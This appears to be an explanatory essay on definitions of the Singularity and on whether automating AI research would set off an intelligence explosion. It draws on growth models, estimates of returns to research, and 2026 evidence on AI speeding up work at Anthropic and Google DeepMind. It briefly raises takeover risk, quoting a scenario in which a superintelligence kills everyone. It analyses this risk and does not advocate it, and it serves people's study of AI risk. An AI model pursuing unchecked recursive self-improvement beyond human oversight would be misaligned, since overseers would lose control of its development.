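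| Growth | Output after one year, starting from 1 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| United States, past 150 years | 1.02 | 35 years |
| Nordhaus | 1.2 | 3.8 years |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 1.3 | 2.6 years |
| Hanson, slower figure | 4,096 | 1 month |

The first two thresholds are close together, and both are far below Hanson's. An economy could pass Nordhaus's threshold and still be growing at about 1/45 of the rate Hanson expects.

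Other economists classify explosive growth by the shape of its curve. *Economic growth under transformative AI*, by Trammell and Korinek, uses two categories from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018). In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. Kurzweil's double exponential growth would be Type I, and the squared law that produces a mathematical singularity is Type II.

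Growth can meet a definition based on speed without meeting one based on shape, and vice versa. If the growth rate jumped to 25 per cent a year and stayed there, it would pass Nordhaus's threshold but would not be an explosion of either type. If the growth rate began at 2 per cent a year and doubled every century, that would be a Type I explosion, but the rate would take more than 330 years to reach 20 per cent.

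### What growth rates capture and what they miss

The great advantage of a growth threshold is that people can check whether it has been met. Statisticians could announce that world output had grown by 30 per cent, though perhaps a year late and with some revisions. The threshold also measures a change that would affect people who had never heard of AI. But nobody could observe that growth would rise without limit, because that is a claim about the whole future, and output can't become infinite. The two types of explosion are therefore useful for describing models, but not for dating an event.

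Economists can also look for early signs. In one of Nordhaus's simulations, growth passes 20 per cent a year at about the point where 80 per cent of income goes to capital rather than labour. Capital's share in the United States had been rising since 2000, but at a rate that would bring it to 80 per cent only around 2100. Of his six tests, two were weakly positive and the rest were negative or ambiguous, and he put the Singularity a century or more away. His data ended around 2015, so his tests are more useful as a way to watch for an economic Singularity than as a current forecast.

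The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Cunningham quotes, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, almost exactly Nordhaus's threshold for the Singularity. If takeoff is slow, the world will therefore roughly meet Nordhaus's definition before growth becomes extreme.

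Economic growth may give no warning of a superintelligence. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's expectation that growth will stay at 5 per cent a year until a superintelligence kills everyone within seconds. Under a growth definition, humanity would then go extinct without a Singularity. Any definition that excludes this case leaves out what many people fear most about superintelligence.

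Economic growth might also not reflect a flood of inventions if society was too slow to use them. Finney suggested in 1998 that ideas might leave laboratories much faster than people could adopt them, which is close to Vinge's glut. Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than anyone could put into practice. If he is right, the economy might grow at about the same pace after machines took over invention, because a shortage of ideas never limited its growth.

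The exact figure is also arbitrary, because nothing special happens to an economy between 19 and 21 per cent growth. Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* reports that Cotra used a range of 20 to 30 per cent for "transformative AI", which avoids giving one number too much importance. Her definition also requires AI to drive the growth, whereas a boom with some other cause could meet Nordhaus's.

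### The test case

The test case has no superhuman minds, weak or strong, and the future is about as hard to forecast as before. The machines at least meet Chalmers's definition of AI, but his second premise is false in this case because they cannot build anything more intelligent than the best humans.

It is less clear whether the test case meets the growth definitions. Inventions come no faster, so replacing human inventors with AI gives no immediate reason to expect faster growth. But Hanson points out in *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's simulation even though the rate of innovation stays constant. The test case could therefore eventually reach an economic Singularity, and so could a world where people still did all the research.

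Nordhaus gives an example of why removing the last person might still seem special. Output per pilot doubles when an aircraft needs one pilot instead of two, and becomes infinite when it needs none. In the test case, inventions per human researcher would also become infinite, even though the number of inventions would not change.

| Definition | Is the test case the Singularity? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
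| Vinge: superhuman minds | No | The machines think no faster or better than people |
| Magnus: forecasts fail | No | New technology is about as predictable as before |
| Chalmers: intelligence explosion | No | There is AI, but no AI+ or AI++ |
| Nordhaus: growth above 20 per cent | Not by itself | It depends on the rest of the economy |
| Erdil and Besiroglu: output above 130 per cent of its previous peak (their "explosive growth") | Not by itself | It depends on the rest of the economy |
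| Aghion and colleagues: Type I or Type II explosion | Not by itself | Steady invention neither causes an explosion nor rules one out |
| Hanson: doubling in weeks or months | Not by itself | Replacing the inventors does not speed up growth |

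## Whether automated invention must run away

Good wrote that once an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. If that were true of any AI able to design its successor, automated invention and the explosion would come almost together, and it would hardly matter which one people used to date the Singularity. But each machine might design a better successor and take longer to do it than the machine before. Progress would then slow down even though machines had permanently replaced people in research, and automated invention would have happened without an intelligence explosion.

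The test case is an extreme example of this, because its machines never get better at inventing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the more common expectation, a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds still better systems. Whether the loop runs away depends on how much each increase in the workforce improves the systems.

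### Three ways the loop can go

Economists have a standard model of research, which Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of AI technology and R the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ shows how well research can be shared out. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.62 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β shows how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

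growth rate = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

While people do the research, the growth rate falls as A rises unless more researchers join. Once AI does all the research, R depends on A. If A measures how efficiently AI uses its computers, doubling A lets the same computers do twice as much research. R is then proportional to A, so

growth rate ∝ A^(λ−β)

Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of A takes 12 months. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−1), so the next doubling takes 2^(1−λ) times as long as the one before.

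| | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1.0 | λ = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 1.23 times | The same | 0.81 times |
| 1st doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd doubling | 14.8 months | 12 months | 9.7 months |
| 5th doubling | 27.6 months | 12 months | 5.2 months |
| 10th doubling | 78 months | 12 months | 1.8 months |
| Time for all ten | 30 years | 10 years | 4.7 years |
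| Infinite A | Never | Never | After about 64 months |

The 64 months are the sum of the series 12 + 9.7 + 7.9 + …, which is 12 / (1 − 0.812).

Economists usually assume that λ is no more than 1, since extra researchers are more likely to get in each other's way than to make everyone else more productive. Even then, the loop speeds up if the ratio λ/β is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. This ratio measures the returns to research, which is the number of times technology doubles when the total research effort to date doubles.

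No human researchers are left in any of the three columns. If the Singularity only requires AI to do the inventing, it has happened in all three, including the first, where the tenth doubling takes six and a half years, but if it requires an explosion, it has happened only in the last. Bostrom's equation produced similar curves, but researchers can at least try to estimate the returns to research from data.

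### Why infinity needs ever shorter rounds

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this kind of equation makes infinity look too easy to reach. It treats improvement as continuous, but a real loop goes in rounds. An AI designs a successor, which must be trained before it can start on the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If rounds cannot be shorter than some minimum, only a finite number can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total improvement by that date is also finite, however large the individual improvements are.

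If each round takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. Even a small fixed improvement in each round would then add up to more than any finite level within that time. Rounds of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on shrink too slowly for this, because their total length grows without limit.

Setting a minimum length for each round changes the third column of the table considerably. If each doubling is one round, and training and testing a new system always takes at least three months, the first seven doublings still take 49 months in total. The eighth would have taken 2.8 months but now takes three, as does every later one. In month 64, when the equation without the minimum gives infinity, A is about 4,000 times its starting level and growing 16-fold a year.

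Ord finds a trajectory like this quite plausible. Progress would begin at its human pace, accelerate as the rounds got shorter, settle into a much steeper exponential at machine speed, and finally level off. Growth would be faster than exponential for a while but would not head toward infinity. Kurzweil also preferred an equation with no infinity in it, because he could not see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. Such a trajectory would not meet any definition that requires a Type II explosion, though people living through it might not accept that as a reason to say that the Singularity had not happened.

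Some measures can also go to infinity when little has changed. Suppose an AI makes one mistake in every hundred tasks, then one in every thousand, and eventually none. Its average time between mistakes goes to infinity, but its success rate has only risen from 99 to 100 per cent. Progress can also become dangerously fast without the curve changing shape. Ord points out that if AI simply made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

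### When improvements reproduce

Yudkowsky compared the intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement sets off more than one further improvement. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, turns this idea into a number much like the one epidemiologists use to tell whether a disease is spreading:

reproduction number = (gain × share that gets through) / hardening

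The gain is how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of research. Some of the gain doesn't reach the next system, for instance because people have no time to check the AI's results. Hardening is how much more difficult the same improvement makes further progress. If the gain is 10 per cent, 60 per cent of it reaches the next system and research becomes 5 per cent harder, the reproduction number is 0.1 × 0.6 / 0.05 = 1.2, and improvements build on each other. If only 40 per cent reaches the next system, the number is 0.8 and improvements die away. In the simple model above, where the whole gain reaches the next system, the reproduction number is λ/β.

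This formula leaves out the amount of money or computing power behind the research. A rich company can therefore progress very fast while its number is below 1, and a loop that has just passed 1 may look like ordinary progress. Even when the number is above 1, the length of the development cycle limits the acceleration. With a number of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the effect of an extra improvement takes almost two years to double, however much the company spends.

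Burtsev also allows for human researchers remaining part of the process. If they check and use the AI's work efficiently, the number could pass 1 while they are still indispensable, so an explosion could begin before invention was automated. It could also begin without any one laboratory passing the threshold. Suppose each improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other, which reads the first laboratory's papers and hires its staff. Neither laboratory could sustain the process alone, but across both, each improvement leads to 1.1 more.

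The same formula shows how an explosion could end. If a line of research has a limit, hardening rises steeply as researchers approach it, and the number drops back below 1. A new kind of AI with more room for improvement might start the process again.

### What the data suggest

The model offers a simple way to estimate returns from the past. If technology has grown at a steady rate, R^λ must have risen just fast enough to offset A^(−β), which means that

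λ/β = growth rate of technology / growth rate of research effort

The economist Karthik Tadepalli applies this to AI in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The paper puts growth in the efficiency of AI systems at about 2.5-fold a year and growth in the staff of leading AI companies at about 2.4-fold. The logarithmic growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and their ratio is 1.07, just above the threshold.

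Other researchers have made similar estimates. Davidson and Houlden used progress in computer vision to choose a value for the simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, and in 2024 Ege Erdil and two colleagues studied computer chess. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill warn that the data behind the debate are less reliable than most people realize.

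| Estimate | Returns to research | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, efficiency of AI systems | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden, computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues, computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Four of the five ranges include 1, so they allow for both a loop that fades and one that explodes. Staff numbers are also a crude measure of research effort, since they include people who do no research and leave out the computing power researchers use.

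Tadepalli thinks that AI must become capable of a growing share of research tasks as well as more efficient. With efficiency gains alone, the tasks that people still have to do would limit progress, while learning new tasks without becoming more efficient would divide the same computing power among more tasks. The estimated returns for capability are higher than those for efficiency, at 3.45, but with an even wider range of 0.60 to 8.22. Both figures exceed 1 in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, though this is not the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on which values the simulations include. The rate of efficiency progress matters most. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations where that rate was in the slowest fifth of the assumed range, compared with 85 per cent of those where it was in the fastest fifth.

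In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask instead whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. They roughly calculate that for the loop to sustain itself, each one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Even with a generous estimate of how much AI helps Anthropic's staff, the gain per point since early 2025 is about 9 per cent, though they think it has been increasing. Tadepalli's result is compatible with this, because it concerns where current trends lead if they continue.

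### Computing power and experiments

AI research requires computers to test ideas as well as people or machines to think of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. If AI multiplied the number of researchers a thousandfold but the number of chips stayed the same, most of the new researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

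Davidson examines this objection in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. Economists often combine two inputs, here research labour L and computing power C, in a formula such as

research output = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. If ρ is −0.2 and L becomes infinite, the first term vanishes and output is (½)^(−5) × C, or 32 times C. An unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would therefore speed up progress only about 30-fold if L and C start out equal.

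The ceiling is extremely sensitive to ρ. It is 2 when ρ is −1 and about a million when ρ is −0.05. Nobody has measured ρ well, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the main attempt as inconclusive. In the discussion of his essay, Davidson agreed with a reader that ρ is probably closer to zero than −0.2. The reader argued that the ratio of researchers to computing power has changed enormously over the years, so if ρ were strongly negative, one of the two should have become a hard bottleneck by now. Davidson found this less convincing if the scarce resource is experiments close in size to the largest models, which become more expensive as the models grow.

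Another reply is that better algorithms also save computing power. Eth and Davidson observe in Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that past improvements have made experiments and training runs more efficient. The same chips could therefore run more and more experiments. That helps only as long as useful experiments do not grow in size as fast as their efficiency improves.

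A company could get better evidence by giving its research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power and comparing their results, though Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive. They suggest it would be cheaper to vary the amount of AI labour, and cheaper still to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers or twice the computers.

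Even with plenty of computers, the work may be impossible to divide among so many researchers. The model assumes that doubling their number always helps by the same proportion, whether there are a thousand or a trillion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. It still concludes that automating research would probably cause a technological explosion.

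### Weak links

Jones compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. If AI does some tasks almost for free, the remaining ones determine how much gets done. Karnofsky's 99 per cent example showed the harshest version, in which people's share of the work limits the speed-up to 100-fold. Tadepalli uses a more general formula. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and does them instantly, the most that research can speed up is

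(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ shows how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. At σ = 0 it can't do so at all. Tadepalli's main estimate is 0.61.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Greatest speed-up if σ = 0 | Greatest speed-up if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2 | 6 |
| 90 per cent | 10 | About 370 |
| 99 per cent | 100 | About 130,000 |

So weak links are a much more serious obstacle under some assumptions than others. In this model, AI never learns to do every task, but an explosion can still happen if the share left to people shrinks fast enough. This is a second way an explosion could come before invention is fully automated.

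Weak links can also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. Suppose that training an AI system involves two steps, each using 50 units of computing, and that AI researchers are good at improving only the second. A tenfold cut in the computing used by that step would reduce the total from 100 units to 55. A thousandfold cut would reduce it only to 50.05. Someone who saw the first improvement might think an explosion had begun, when most of the possible gain had already happened.

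The same paper says that abilities may also improve unevenly. Programming and mathematics are relatively easy to check automatically, so AI could get rapidly better at them, and at improving algorithms, without getting much better at messier work. Chalmers allowed for this possibility, an explosion in AI research without a comparable one in other kinds of invention.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

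In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that the hypothesis is a very strong claim, so its defenders need very strong evidence. He cites several of these obstacles as reasons for doubt: good ideas become harder to find, bottlenecks appear, physical resources run out, and performance often rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He concludes that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom provides enough evidence to outweigh them.

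The first of these reasons is correct but not decisive. One of Thorstad's examples is Moore's law, which took about 18 times as many researchers to sustain in 2014 as in 1971. Research effort therefore doubled just over four times, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. That suggests returns of about 5, far above the threshold. Heavy investment in factories and equipment contributed to this growth, so the true figure is probably lower. Still, a loop can accelerate even as ideas get much harder to find, provided that each improvement adds more to the research effort than to the difficulty.

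His point about slow gains in performance depends partly on the choice of scale, as Bostrom's equation does. Chess programs' ratings have risen in a roughly straight line while computing power has grown exponentially, but Ord notes that the rating scale is logarithmic. The programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

Thorstad's argument about the burden of proof is stronger. The estimates of returns are too close to 1, and too uncertain, to show whether an explosion will follow, so nobody can say that it "unquestionably" will. The hypothesis as he defines it also requires the acceleration to continue for a long time. A few years of data cannot establish that, because returns may change as technology advances.

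Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind partly agree. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), they accept that sustained growth towards infinity is a strong assumption, and cite Thorstad in support. They expect obstacles to bend the growth curve into an S-shape well before infinity, but say nobody knows when those obstacles would take effect.

Genewein and colleagues also show how much could change without an explosion. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, investment 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Multiplied together, these make about 11-fold growth a year, which they round down to tenfold. Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective computing power by ten billion. On a more cautious assumption, that costs fall fourfold a year, an AI project that uses $1 billion of computing today would cost less than $1,000 in ten years. They suggest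 that the result might be a series of transformations rather than a single step, in which case searching for one moment to call the "Singularity" could be misguided.

### Software alone, or chips and factories too

Most of these models consider a loop confined to AI software, with a fixed stock of chips. Automated invention in the full sense would also include the chips, the machines that make them and the robots that build the factories. That adds more ways for AI to increase the research effort. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough chances that each loop could sustain an acceleration by itself:

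| Loop | Chance |
|---|---|
| Better software | About 50 per cent |
| Better chip technology | About 65 per cent |
| Producing more chips | About 80 per cent |

These figures are judgements rather than measurements, but there is a good reason for the last to be the highest. Factories and robots that can build more factories and robots will multiply even without new ideas, whereas software can improve only if a person or machine finds a better method.

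But the wider loops are slower. In Ord's examples, better instructions and tools for an existing AI might take seconds to write, a better way of training a new one takes months, and a replacement for the most advanced chip-making process could take decades. A software loop is therefore the most likely to produce a sudden explosion, though according to Forethought's figures it is also the least likely to keep going by itself.

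The loops can also support each other. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model two kinds of feedback, in which progress in one field of research helps other fields and a richer economy pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, even if neither could do so alone. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, output reaches a mathematical singularity within six years if AI does all software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors.

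When the six years begin in that simulation, people still do 95 per cent of the work outside software. If the simulation is even roughly right, an economic explosion could start long before AI had taken over invention in general. But the prediction is only as reliable as the trends behind it, and Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks prevent the explosion unless automation advances fast enough.

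### What 25 researchers expected

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, invited 182 AI researchers to discuss what they thought would happen. Twenty-five agreed to an interview of 40 to 60 minutes in August or September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

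Twenty of the researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over research. They disagreed about what would happen next. In 16 interviews, researchers cited technical limits as reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven mentioned computing power, and five mentioned data.

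Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. A doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce groundbreaking ideas, partly because even experts struggle to recognize such ideas in advance. Fifteen of the 25 similarly distinguished between choosing what to investigate and carrying out the work, and often expected the choosing to be harder for AI. But one professor saw no obstacle to AI doing the work of a PhD student, and expected it to search through possible designs on a huge scale.

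Each side had an explanation for the other's views. Company researchers said they had watched AI overcome one supposed limit after another, and one of them found academics less well informed than many politicians. Sceptics replied that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they have to impress investors. Some company researchers admitted that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join those companies.

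The study cannot show how common these opinions are. Field and colleagues did not choose participants at random, and they found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations. People who think the subject is silly may also have been less willing to spend an hour discussing it. The interviews are more than a year old, which is a long time in this field.

The interviewers' wording may also have hidden some of the disagreement. They defined an intelligence explosion as a process in which each AI builds a better one "faster and better than the last time", resulting in exponential growth. In the simple model these are different outcomes, because under exponential growth every doubling takes as long as the one before. A researcher who expected AI to keep improving at a steady rate and one who expected it to run away could both have said they believed in an intelligence explosion.

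## Whether it has already happened: the evidence and the dispute of 2026

When Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in 2025, outsiders knew little about how far AI companies had automated their own work. By late 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published figures on this, and METR had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. In July 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Elon Musk both said that the Singularity had begun. Many researchers disagreed, often because they defined the word differently.

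### How much of the work AI does

In a securities filing of October 2026, Anthropic reported that its AI model, Claude, had written over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Over the third quarter, daily code contributions per engineer were more than 45 times their 2024 level. These figures do not show who decided what the code should do. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line.

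Another of Anthropic's figures measures something closer to automated invention. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Humans still supervised this work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may overstate Claude's role, but a constant bias couldn't explain the rise, since the February figure was close to zero.

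Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that, by Google DeepMind's count, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

The two companies' figures could describe the same way of working, even though they sound contradictory. If a programmer tells an AI what to build, reads the result and asks for two corrections, the AI has written all the code, but the change still needed a person. Counting the changes that needed a person is the better guide to automated invention, and by that count people were still involved in most of Google DeepMind's coding.

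### Whether progress has sped up

A company can automate most of its coding without progressing any faster. Google DeepMind said in October that AI had not significantly sped up the company's progress, and that an internal index of its models' capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

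On 29 November, however, The News International published an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He may have meant only the "prosaic" sense of the term, in which AI helps people build its successors. Both statements could also be true if research is getting harder and AI's help has been making up for it. In that case, the index would have slowed without AI, but the index alone couldn't show that.

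METR found a clear speed-up at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which draws on scores for unreleased models, records of computing use, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that the models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

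METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 without it. Most of AI's contribution comes from people using it as a research assistant. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as seeing only "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) had criticized the company for overlooking the possibility of research speeding up substantially before AI had automated all of it.

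Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removals in a statement printed by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but found it hard to say by how much. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR's staff also disagreed among themselves.

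The index may overstate the change because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check. The earlier pace METR used for comparison may also have been unusually slow.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Anthropic's staff give much larger figures for their own work than METR gives for the company.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| More than 45 times | Code contributed per engineer per day, compared with 2024 |
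| About 12 times | Staff's own estimates of their productivity with the newest internal model |
| About 2 times | The pace at which the company's models improve |

The productivity estimates come from informal polls on the company's messaging system. METR regarded them as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a broader survey of AI users in May, METR (2026) found that people who said AI made them three times as fast put the gain in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times (these figures are medians). This may be because people use AI for tasks that were hardly worth doing before.

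The meaning of "productive" also matters. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier claim that AI had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. Taken literally, the claim means that Anthropic would be equally happy to keep AI or to give it up and have its technical employees do all their work four times as fast, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The essay calls a gain that large very unlikely.

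Amdahl's law also limits the benefit of faster coding. If a researcher spends five hours of a ten-hour day writing code and AI makes her eight times as fast at it, the coding takes 0.6 hours and the whole day's work takes 5.6, so she is about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even instant coding could not make her more than twice as fast unless she changed what she worked on.

Researchers do change what they work on, so the real gain could be higher. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, started from a report that Anthropic's contributors had merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output, under standard economic assumptions and if a line of code was worth as much as before. Some colleagues at METR disagreed. The assumption about the value of code is especially doubtful when machines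 can write vast amounts of it at little cost.

Progress also depends on computing power for experiments, so doubling researchers' output does not necessarily double a company's pace. Earlier in 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. In August, Anthropic still did not think its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's higher estimate came less than three months later and included newer models that the company had not released.

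### Faster, or faster and faster?

Even a well-established doubling would not show that the gains were compounding. Suppose a company's models gain 10 points a year on an index, and AI assistance raises this to 20. If the assistance gets no better after that, the models will gain 20 points every year. If each gain improves the assistance, they might gain 20 points in the first year, 30 in the next and 45 in the year after. The scores after one year would be the same in both cases, so nobody could use them to tell which was happening.

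METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, and thought the risk of more acceleration was significant. But it had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

Release dates offer another hint. Shivam reports that 444 days passed between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's next frontier model came 186 days later, and the one after that 73 days later. In 2026 the average gap fell to about 60 days. A self-improving loop needs shorter rounds to keep accelerating. The gaps between releases measure the length of a round only very roughly, because a company can release smaller improvements more often and chooses what gets a new version number.

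Progress can also accelerate because people have invented something. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models explain METR's result less well, since most of METR's comparison period came after the first of them. But a steeper curve alone is still poor evidence that AI is improving itself.

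### Choosing what to try next

AI has become good at carrying out research that somebody else has planned. Anthropic reports that AI systems could reproduce the results of published papers about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had almost mastered this test fifteen months later. To take over research, AI would also need what researchers call "research taste", the ability to decide which problems and experiments are worthwhile.

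Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested part of it by separating the choice of experiments from the programming. One AI agent designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while another, which used the same model in every run, wrote and ran the code. The eight tasks covered problems in AI research, such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same programming agent but could not use AI to plan their experiments. The best human attempt on each task served as the standard.

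The main score measures how efficiently a researcher uses computing time. If the best expert reached a result after 40 hours and a model reached it after 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 2.3. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model probably beat the experts, but the margin is uncertain. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. The best models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

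The quality of the models' final results showed no such acceleration and doubled only every 14.6 months throughout. The trends differ because the efficiency score depends on how quickly a model matches the expert. If one model does so after 20 hours and another after 10, and neither then improves further, the second model's efficiency score is twice as high, although it found nothing better. Using less computing time would help an AI company, but a self-improving loop also has to keep producing better AI.

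When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a published forecasting model, the chance of a "taste-only singularity", in which better research taste is enough to keep progress accelerating, rose from 51 to 88 per cent. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Both results depend on the trend continuing, though it is less than a year old, and on the tasks being a fair sample of real research. The tasks are easier to judge than much real research because results come back quickly and have a clear score. People also chose the problems beforehand.

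AI does worse at judging research plans and proposing its own. In Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, models pick the better proposal from each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model in the original study agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 for guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, newer models scored near or below chance.

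*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared over 90,000 AI-written proposals with papers that human scientists later published in 2026. The AI agents were better at finding the general directions a field would take than at turning them into the specific methods people used. Overall, the agents fell well short of the communities of human scientists.

The gap also appears outside AI research. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of real experiments in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. The two best agents met about 41 per cent of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well, and their responses to one-sentence hints suggested that they often had the knowledge to choose the right next step but didn't apply it.

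The design of these tests favours the human choice. An agent could lose marks for proposing a better experiment than the laboratory had run, and a brilliant new idea would not match any published paper. TasteVal avoids this problem by scoring what an experiment achieves. Together, the results suggest that AI can now plan experiments very well when someone gives it a clear problem and a way to measure success. Its ability to find good problems is much less certain.

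### What AI discovered and what people contributed

The discoveries of 2026 are stronger evidence of AI's ability than any benchmark, but only some of them could help to build better AI.

In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, and a computer has checked every step. The hypothesis was one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so it would be odd to deny that AI can contribute original ideas. Alpöge did guide the approach, but he says in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The theorem does not make computers faster or AI easier to train.

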